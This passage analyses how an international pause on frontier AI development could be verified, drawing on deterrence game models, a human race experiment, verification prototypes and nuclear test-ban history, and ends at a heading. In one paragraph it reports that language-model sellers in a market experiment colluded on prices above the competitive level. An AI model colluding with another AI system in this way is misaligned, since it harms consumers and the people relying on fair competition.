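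The chance of being caught by its rival is what deters a government from cheating. Suppose American inspectors and spies would catch a Chinese violation half the time, while their Chinese counterparts would catch an American one only a tenth of the time. If the gain from cheating lasts one year, China needs a patience factor of 0.48 to keep to the pause, and the United States needs 0.82. The side with the better intelligence service is then harder to deter, and it could make the pause more stable by giving the other side's inspectors more access.

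Keppo and colleagues also ran this kind of market with language models as the sellers, ten times for each condition. Two patient sellers that could see each other's past prices settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When only one of them could see the other's prices, the figure fell to 7 per cent. This fits the theory, but weaker deterrence may not be the whole explanation, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices also finds it harder to start coordinating.

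Racing forever after a single finding of cheating would be reckless if the finding could be wrong. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who punish only once they have enough statistical evidence. One of the paper's two procedures limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, but it works only against cheats who behave the same way in every round. The other can handle cheats who vary their behaviour, but it doesn't limit the chance of false punishment in this way.

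### How inspections could raise the patience factor

Verification may also change the patience factor, δ. A government that values next year's benefits at 97 per cent of this year's, and gives the agreement an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year, has a δ of 0.78. If inspections raised that chance to 95 per cent, for example by settling disputes before either side walked out, δ would be 0.92.

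With Gan's payoffs and a gain that lasts one year, raising the patience factor from 0.78 to 0.92 would cut the minimum share of violations that inspectors have to catch each year from 13 or 14 per cent to 4 per cent. An inspection system that caught few violations could therefore still be worth having if it made both governments expect the pause to last.

The AI Futures Project estimates a 50 per cent chance that Plan A's deal fails by 2040. Over ten years, that is equivalent to about a 93 per cent chance of surviving each year. Multiplying this by the same 97 per cent weight on next year's benefits gives a patience factor of about 0.9. However, inspections could also lower the deal's chance of survival if they led to frequent accusations. No one has measured whether inspections would raise or lower that chance overall in an AI agreement.

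### Getting both sides to stop

Enough monitoring makes a mutual pause possible in Gan's game, but racing remains an equilibrium because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too. A mutual pause therefore also requires each government to expect the other to take part.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models how two competing firms come to stop developing a technology. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each firm develops its technology until it chooses to stop, after which it can't restart. Better technology brings higher profits, especially when the rival is behind, but pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends all profits. This risk disappears once both firms have stopped. Detection in this model means learning that a rival has stopped, so it is closer to confirming compliance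 than to catching a cheat.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop once the danger outweighs the profit from going further. A firm can safely stop first because it knows its rival will see this and follow. If detection is delayed, the firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. With a long enough delay, a firm that expects its rival to carry on will carry on too, and the race can continue until disaster strikes. Even then, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

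In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, an endless race can sustain itself only if the average delay before one side learns that the other has stopped exceeds 15 periods, even though disaster would strike after one period on average. Stopping first is attractive even when the rival will probably not find out in time, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as continuing to race. If both governments thought the danger was that great, and each knew that the other would stop too once it had proof, a delay of a few months would be unlikely to keep them racing.

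The results change if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever it learned. Faster news then makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing to develop until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, the firms can both stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the average delay is between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it is less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again.

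With the example's other values, faster detection does this harm only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Two governments that had negotiated a pause would presumably trust each other more than that, but the range would change with other values. The problem matters most in the first weeks of a pause, when each government may want to see the other's data centres stop before its own. The governments could halt in small stages and check each one, so that neither would be far ahead in stopping. Either could also restart if the other failed to follow. Fudenberg and Koh expect that allowing firms to resume could help them stop earlier, since each could threaten to race again, but they haven't yet published that analysis.

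### What people do when they can see a rival race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a simplified race. The main analysis covers 338 participants. Each participant played one of two companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

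Each round also paid a few points.

| Choices in a round | Points for the first player | Points for the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| First player Safe, second Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

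Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each over nine rounds, the average length. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. The temptation to cheat was still strong, because one Unsafe step was enough to win the whole prize against an opponent who always played Safe, and it carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the highest-risk group.

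From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

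The clearest pattern, which came from an unplanned analysis, was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some situations, but the effect depended on what both players had just done, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

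Players always saw what their opponents had done, so the experiment didn't test monitoring. It suggests that seeing every violation may not be enough when the only available response is to race as well. But the players had made no agreement, couldn't talk to each other and were playing for a few pounds, so the rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence of how often governments would break a treaty. Players' tendency to copy their opponents is more relevant. It suggests that people respond to a violation by racing, as deterrence in Gan's game requires, but also that one mistaken accusation could start a race between two honest governments.

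### Whether a government would carry out its threat

A cheating government has little to fear from being caught if its rival would then do nothing. In Gan's game, the rival's threat to restart is credible only if R, its payoff from racing, is greater than S, its payoff from waiting while the cheat advances. With the example's values, restarting gives the rival back half of the strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in danger to the rival's survival. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the rival would restart.

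The margin disappears if racing is more dangerous. With the other values unchanged, a government that put the chance of catastrophe in a race above about 53 per cent would do better to wait than race. Its rival could then cheat openly, and monitoring wouldn't deter it. Gan's simulation of an immediate race, based partly on estimates from the AI Futures Project, gives an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the threat to race isn't credible until the pause has lasted 6.1 months and safety research has made a race less deadly.

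Lower risks create a different problem. When Gan assumes a much safer technology, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe from an immediate race, the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the pause is then worth so little that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only at the very beginning. Greater fear of AI therefore makes staying in the pause more valuable, but it also makes the threat to resume racing less credible.

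Governments could reduce this conflict by agreeing on punishments other than racing, such as sanctions, a ban on chip sales or the destruction of the secret data centre. The threat would be more credible if carrying it out were less dangerous than a race. It might also deter cheating with less monitoring. If a government caught cheating ended up with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the required chance of timely detection would fall from 32 to 22 per cent.

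### How convincing a finding has to be

Gan assumes that findings are always true. If they can be wrong, a government has to decide whether to restart based on how likely it thinks the accusation is to be correct. If it puts that probability at a, waiting is worth aS + (1 − a)C and restarting is worth R. With the example's payoffs, restarting is better only if a is above 79 per cent.

An alarm that is right only two times in three, like the one in the earlier example, would fall short of that. The government would investigate or wait for a second, independent alarm before restarting, and either would use up part of its response window. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that convincing evidence arrives in time. If inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of raising an alarm within the window, but only half of their alarms led to convincing evidence before it closed, the effective chance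 would be 20 per cent, too low to deter cheating in Gan's example.

A government might also have evidence it can't show, such as a report from a spy inside the project, whereas in Gan's game both governments see every finding. The government could still restart, but other countries might believe that it was the one breaking the agreement. A government that expected this reaction might hesitate, and its rival could count on that.

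### How much depends on the chosen payoffs

Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, so the 32 per cent shouldn't serve as a target for inspectors. If each country valued complete control at 8 instead of 4, the required chance of timely detection would rise to 50 per cent, and at 20 it would be 62 per cent. The countries would also pay for more monitoring, because they would gain more from avoiding a dangerous race. At both values the maximum rate would still be above the minimum, so in this example an agreement would become more expensive but remain possible.

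If T, the payoff for cheating alone, were 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, keeping both sides in the pause would require an 83 per cent chance of detection. The minimum monitoring rate would be about 0.15 a month, nearly three times what the countries would pay for. A government might well put T that high if it expects secret superintelligence to give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

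It is also unclear how far a cheating country must get before its rival can no longer respond. Gan counts a breakout by the follower as successful once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. In the simulation, the follower can do this if it starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits for the whole 36-month pause. But the leader then restarts with more chips than it had before, and is still first to reach AI better than the best human experts, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, for example to build a weapon or disable the leader's data centres.

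## How confidence and risk change as a pause grows longer

A government that joins a pause while monitoring is weak can hope for better detection tools within a few years. But by then its rival may find it easier to cheat, because the rival will have more chips and better algorithms than when it signed. Whether a long pause gets safer or more dangerous depends on which of these changes is faster.

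### How ready the tools are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many verification methods and estimated how long each would take to design and put into use. A "high" rating means people basically know how to do it. "Medium" means the method needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They rated very difficult technical projects and politically intractable ideas "low."

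| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and put into use |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of AI chips and data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Cameras, seals and other signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Operating licences for existing chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Enclosures that destroy a chip if anyone opens them | Medium | 1–5 years |
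| Sealed second processors that enforce rules on AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates and call the assumptions behind them "very optimistic". They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two years after they published the estimates, that will has not appeared, so even the methods that would take less than a year may be no closer. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar complaint about Plan A, arguing that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it stipulates the political change the policy needs. Plan A's own contributors give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

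In August 2026, Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide were building the tools full-time, and that total spending to date was below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo Design and was asking the British government to fund the field, an interest Milton discloses in the article. If the estimate of 15 is right, a "medium" project that needed the full 200 person-years would occupy all of these engineers for more than 13 years.

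Many more people study the subject. A workshop in May drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by Oxford's AI governance researchers, had contributors from 24 institutions. A government that needed experts quickly would therefore have people to recruit.

### Designs, prototypes and systems under attack

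Some verification tools exist only as designs, and others are prototypes that work when nobody interferes with them. A treaty would need systems that had also withstood skilled attackers.

Cankaya's system for recording and replaying a data centre's traffic is a design, and Cankaya wants critics to attack it on paper before anyone does so in a laboratory. One part, the gateway, hashes and filters the traffic leaving a cluster. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as a small team.

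Amodo Design is building a verification prototype in Sheffield. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot, which combines network taps with a replay method called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. DiFR re-runs a request with the same random seed and allows for small differences in rounding. The firm is also asking companies and governments which claims they most need to check, since some tools can verify only one kind of rule.

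Amodo Design has also graded the 17 engineering workstreams that Plan A's replay scheme needs. *Fides*, an open-source software project based on Plan A's verification proposals, lists 4 as active, 6 as not started, 7 as not on track and 1 as uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count must be wrong. Work on replay algorithms is active, but work on software that makes inference exactly repeatable has not started, and security for the replay computers is not on track. The workstream graded uncertain is memory wipes.

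*Fides* illustrates how far a prototype can be from a usable system. It passes all 108 of its own tests. In its demonstration, a device hides one training step among its inference work in each reporting period, and the software has about a 46 per cent chance of detecting it in any one period. But the data come from a simulation, and a determined cheat could probably fool the simple program that distinguishes training from inference.

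Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most direct attempt to close this gap. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The equipment should show where the chips are, whether their work matches a declared list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute will then try to defeat it by replacing firmware, faking power readings, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid Computing won't see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

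The company has set four targets for the trial. The estimate of computing work from power use must be within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks. The system must detect an unauthorised move of the chips and network traffic above the approved limit. Lucid Computing must also fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find.

In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 10 per cent could conceal the work of 10,000 of them. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days, so other checks would have to detect their work.

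The project will last 18 months, and Lucid Computing says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips. The company expects the hardest part to be the number of devices that inspectors would have to install on the cables and trust. This equipment also cannot reveal chips that a government never declared.

### Inspectors first, devices later

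A pause could begin before these tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology. In a crisis, two governments might agree to halt work at their largest data centres for a few months and check the halt with inspectors, satellites, spies and export records, all of which their security agencies already trust. During those months they might tolerate measures that neither would accept for years, such as foreign officials beside the server racks or a complete power-off. Meanwhile they would pay for a crash programme to build taps, traffic limiters and secure replay computers, and would negotiate a lasting agreement that relies on them.

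If a crisis would bring in thousands of people and billions of pounds, today's few engineers would do better to prepare inspection procedures and simple monitors for the first weeks of a pause, and leave elaborate cryptography until later. The case for waiting is strongest for work that a larger team could finish sooner. It is weaker for new chips, because even after engineers have designed them, factories need years to make enough to replace much of the existing stock. Scher and Thiergart would start early on chip tracking, sealed processors, chips that can only do inference, and data centres that both sides trust.

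Better detection later in a pause can make up for much of the confidence that weak early checks fail to give a government. Suppose the government starts with a 20 per cent estimate of q, the chance that its rival has a secret project. Inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching such a project each year for two years, then a 40 per cent chance each year for three. If they find nothing, the estimate falls to 4.2 per cent after five years. It would have been 12.9 per cent without the improvement and 1.9 per cent with the better methods from the start. But a project that inspectors find in the fourth year may already have had three years to work, so late detection raises S, the value of pausing while the rival cheats, by less than early detection would.

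Verification will not necessarily improve throughout a long pause. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that can resist highly capable AI working for the cheat. Under Plan A, both inspectors and cheats would have expert-level AI from the mid-2030s.

### Why the response window shrinks

Cheating can become easier even if the rival's visible AI doesn't improve. Gan shows how this could happen in a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the same research effort goes twice as fast after a year.

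A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause therefore has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but it has more chips. Catching up would take 12 months if it started on the first day, 8.61 months if it started after one year and 5.74 months if it started after two. The time doesn't halve each year because much of the follower's progress comes from copying what the leader already knows, which more chips don't speed up.

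A fixed standard for inspectors would then become too weak. Suppose they aim to discover cheating within a year, which is adequate at the start. If the follower begins to cheat in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met their target, but the follower caught up more than a month before the discovery.

Eventually, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's main example, the minimum rate of 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the response window in months, reaches the most that each country would pay for, 1.5/27, when

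w = 0.383 × 27/1.5 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at two years, but monitoring would lower each country's payoff by 1.8, to 0.7, which is less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Both countries would prefer to end the agreement, even if neither had cheated.

### What moves the time limit

Gan changed the assumptions one at a time, keeping the proposed length of the pause at 36 months.

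| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
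| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because only 4.2 months of the pause remain, about as long as the follower needs to catch up. A secret advance begun any later could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In the main example, the follower does less safety research than the leader. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, and inspectors checked, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Applied to the example, that reduction lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. A country then has less to gain from cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit would disappear if checking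 the research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

The result for countries with equal compute shows the risk of relying on today's American lead. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could then begin only if monitoring cost much less than Gan assumes. At half the assumed cost, the critical window would be 3.45 months, which would allow the agreement to begin.

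Greater danger doesn't simply extend the limit either. With the higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4 months. An agreement would be possible only in the roughly four months between.

These dates are illustrations, not estimates of how long a treaty would last, because they use the same invented payoffs and costs as the rest of Gan's example. They also assume that passing the leader's frozen level is decisive, which it may not be. After passing that level, the follower would have nothing left to copy and would advance at about 13 per cent of the speed the leader could manage from the same point.

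### Comparing the limit with a five-year pause

Plan A's pause at expert level lasts from 2035 to 2040, which is about three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The table extends Gan's equations to a pause of that length. The first three catch-up times come from Gan, and the last two are approximate.

| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Chance of detection needed, per year | Highest workable cost of monitoring, as a share of Gan's assumption |
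|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 32% | 174% |
| 1 year | 8.6 months | 41% | 125% |
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 55% | 83% |
| 3 years | about 3.5 months | 73% | about 51% |
| 4 years | about 2 months | 90% | about 29% |

The last column compares the two trends. For the pause to remain worthwhile, a given level of detection would have to cost 17 per cent less than Gan's figure after two years, and about 70 per cent less after four. Nobody knows whether verification could become cheaper that quickly, because nobody has run a complete system and measured its cost.

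In this example, inspectors need only about a one in three chance of catching a cheat during the first year. Spies and site visits might provide that, and better devices would have time to arrive before the requirement reached 90 per cent. But if engineers began work on sealed processors only when the pause started, the processors would come into use after the 18.9-month limit, based on Scher and Thiergart's range of two to five years.

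Plan A also differs from Gan's example in ways that could move the limit earlier or later. It pauses at expert level, whereas Gan's two countries pause when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems. A secret advance from expert level could be much more dangerous, because superintelligence would be closer. But Gan assumes that the cheating country's research speeds up as its total stock of chips grows. If inspectors could account for every new chip and stop declared data centres from doing forbidden work, a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start.

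### Whether to keep making chips

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks during a pause only because the follower's research capacity grows. If no new chips reached a secret project and its methods didn't improve, a follower that began cheating in the fourth year would take as long to catch up as one that began on the first day. Partly limiting compute growth would also help. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, cooperation in the model would end after about three and a half years.

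Capping chip production is the most direct way to achieve this. Governments could let factories replace worn-out chips but not enlarge the total. Inspectors would also have fewer new chips to track. A cap wouldn't stop researchers from improving algorithms, which would let hidden chips do more. It would also be expensive, since the same chips run the AI services that people may still use during a pause.

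Plan A does the opposite and lets the stock of chips grow, partly because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. Abundant chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more computing power. For example, they could build models that reason in readable text, even if reasoning in a form people can't follow would be more efficient.

If the agreement collapsed, the countries would start racing again with far more chips than before. To reduce this danger, Plan A proposes putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, each close to the rival's territory. Neither country could defend its data centres there if the agreement broke down, so each would destroy its own as it left, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance.

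This could work if both governments were sure the chips would be destroyed. Each would have to trust demolition equipment in buildings full of the other's technology, and Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host likely targets. The plan also does nothing about hidden chips, which would become more valuable once the declared ones were gone. A cap on production looks safer to a government that expects the agreement to break down, while one that expects the agreement to last has more reason to want the extra computing for safety research.

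### Restarting quickly

In Gan's example, each month the leader needs to restart its own development shortens the agreement by about four months. A government could avoid that delay by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a restart, who would give the order and which data centres would resume first.

Physical preparations are more awkward. A country that kept its training networks in place and its research teams together could resume within days, but it could also cheat within days, and its rival would see the preparations as a threat. Plan A removes the training networks, which slows cheating but also delays an honest country's response. Governments could store the equipment under joint seal, so that either could retrieve it but the other would know.

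### Reviews and exit conditions

Governments could divide a long pause into short terms, renewing it at scheduled reviews. At each review, they would compare the latest estimate of the response window with what inspectors can detect. If the window had shrunk, they could tighten the detection standard, pay for more monitoring or bring forward the restart.

Short terms limit what a cheat can achieve before the next decision on renewal. In Gan's main example, the time the follower needs to catch up stays above six months until late in the second year. Until then, a secret project started during a six-month term couldn't succeed before that term ended. But if the parties renewed automatically, the project would continue into the next term. Each renewal would therefore need a thorough inspection first, and frequent renewals would also give domestic opponents more chances to end the agreement.

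Governments must also decide what would end the pause for good. A fixed date is easy to check, but it may come before anyone knows how to build more capable AI safely. A technical test would fit the purpose better, though nobody can yet write one that both governments would trust. Under the MIRI draft, governments would wait for alignment research to succeed for several years, but they could disagree about what counts as success.

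A compromise would be a fixed first term, during which a new organisation worked out the conditions for resuming development. Governments would know how long they were committed for, and experts would have time to learn what a good test requires. The choice of experts would matter because companies that expect to profit from resuming would favour an easy test, while an agency that exists only to run the pause might never find the conditions satisfied.

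If the end date is known, a government caught cheating in the last month of a pause loses only a month of cooperation, so the threat of ending the agreement no longer deters it. But it also has little time to get ahead before everyone restarts. Late cheating is most dangerous if even a small secret lead would be valuable in the race that follows, and monitoring should then become stricter towards the end. Governments could also resume development in stages, under the same inspectors, so that nobody expects a race to start on a particular day.

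The agreement should also allow a country to leave early in extraordinary circumstances, because a government with no lawful way out may cheat instead. The notice period should be at least as long as the other side needs to restart. If the other side needs two months but gets only two weeks' notice, the departing country gains a six-week head start without breaking any rule.

It is realistic to plan for a pause ending early. The forecasters gave roughly even odds that Plan A's deal would fail within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of failure during a five-year pause would be about 29 per cent.

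## What arms control shows about evidence and political trust

Better detection should make a government more willing to join a pause, because it lowers q, the probability that the rival is secretly advancing. In similar choices about nuclear weapons since the 1950s, better detection has sometimes narrowed disputes over inspection, but it hasn't always made governments more willing to accept limits. Governments accepted the most intrusive inspections after relations with a rival had improved or an existing system had failed badly. The US Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests long after detection had reached the standard American negotiators once wanted.

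### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air or under water were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that instruments couldn't identify.

The two sides then bargained over the number of visits. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that American officials at first wanted 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.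 A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), put the latest Western offer at 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

Better detection had contributed to the American concessions. In July 1962 a US research programme called Project Vela released early results suggesting that tests were easier to identify than experts had thought. Two senior members of Congress urged Kennedy not to change his position, warning in their *Letter from Rep. Holifield and Sen. Jackson to President Kennedy, July 25* (1962) that the findings were preliminary and that scientists had made serious errors before. A week later Kennedy said that fewer inspections might be enough but that some were still necessary, according to a statement archived on The American Presidency Project's website.

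Scientists did make serious errors, but one of the largest made a nuclear test ban look harder to verify than it was. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the actual number was approximately zero.

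That error mattered more than the difference between three inspections and seven. If one of 100 unidentified tremors in a year were a secret test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If better instruments reduced the unidentified tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 per cent.

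But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had an objection that better instruments could not remove. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history, Soviet officials also came away from two conversations believing that the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections. He insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present.

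In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they didn't need inspectors, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests remained legal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the American military chiefs had made continued testing a condition of their support.

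### Better instruments without a ban

Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The United States still demanded inspections. In 1973 Senator Edmund Muskie entered a 1971 Senate staff report into the record and argued that the demand now had very weak technical grounds (Muskie 1973). Inspections could add useful information only about explosions of roughly one to a few kilotons, and strategic weapons were at least ten times larger.

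A narrower treaty followed in 1974, limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, so monitors now had to estimate the size of each explosion. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains how this led to mistaken accusations. Seismic waves lose less strength under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same size. American analysts knew this but made only about half the correction their data supported, because they didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best correction, the estimates were consistent with every Soviet test staying within the limit.

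Officials also exaggerated how much cheating the measurements could hide. The estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. A test of that size had less than a one in 40 chance of appearing within the 150-kiloton limit. A 200-kiloton test had about a one in five chance, but the chance that three such tests would all appear legal was only about one in a hundred. Random errors are therefore of little use to a government that wants to cheat repeatedly. The faulty correction was more harmful because it pushed every estimate in the same direction.

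The Reagan administration preferred a different method, which measured how fast an explosion crushed a cable buried nearby. When the two countries tried it together in Nevada in 1988, it gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, above the limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. American officials announced that the test had complied, accepting in this case that a measurement could be wrong.

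The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification rules. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to keep testing caused much of the delay, using uncertainty as a reason. Paine worked for an environmental group and both favoured further limits, so they weren't neutral. But a former Pentagon official had said much the same in 1988, explaining that some colleagues liked the cable method because discussing it would use up time and hold off a complete ban.

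Governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and the United States has not ratified it since, so it has never entered into force. Senators disagreed about whether the ban could be verified, whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them, and whether a ban would stop other countries from acquiring their own. Better sensors help with only the first of these disagreements. Days before the vote, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued more broadly that overambitious arms control tends to backfire.

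Detection had little effect on such opponents because it changes only q. For someone who thinks his own country needs to continue testing, the value of an agreement that both sides keep, C, may be negative, in which case the agreement isn't worth joining even if q is zero. Many opponents of an AI pause think the same about AI development, so no inspection system will change their minds.

### Inspectors at missile bases

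Technology doesn't explain why the inspections of the late Cold War began. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other intelligence to verify their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Fifteen years later, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles.

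By Baker's account, the inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length, which they could have done just as well in 1972. Better evidence became available in this case because Cold War tensions had eased and the Soviet government had become willing to admit inspectors.

The inspections may have made the next agreement easier. The two governments tried them on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the long-range missiles that mattered more to their security. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that starting small let governments learn whether they could tolerate the costs and risks.

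Even so, inspections didn't prevent the treaties from breaking down. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring had been adequate. But the accusation didn't bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, in 2023. Even when good verification keeps q low, the patience factor, which includes the chance that an agreement survives, can fall for other reasons.

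### Iraq's undeclared programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Its original inspections concentrated on facilities a country had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

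The negotiators who designed the system knew it would be poor at finding secret facilities. According to the experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find such sites, and believed that most countries couldn't build them and that no government would accept wide-ranging inspections. After Iraq, governments were willing to accept more. The IAEA began using powers it already had, such as testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. From the late 1990s, countries also signed Additional Protocols, which require them to declare more of their activities and let inspectors take samples almost anywhere. These stronger rules spread slowly because each country had to agree to them separately.

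In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) observe that detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, while the commercial technologies that help a government hide a weapons programme improve steadily. Relying on crises to improve verification would be dangerous during a long AI pause. Iraq had not yet built a bomb when its programme came to light, so the IAEA had time to learn from having missed it. If the first serious failure during a pause let a rival build superintelligence, there might be no chance to build a better verification system.

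### How good the record is

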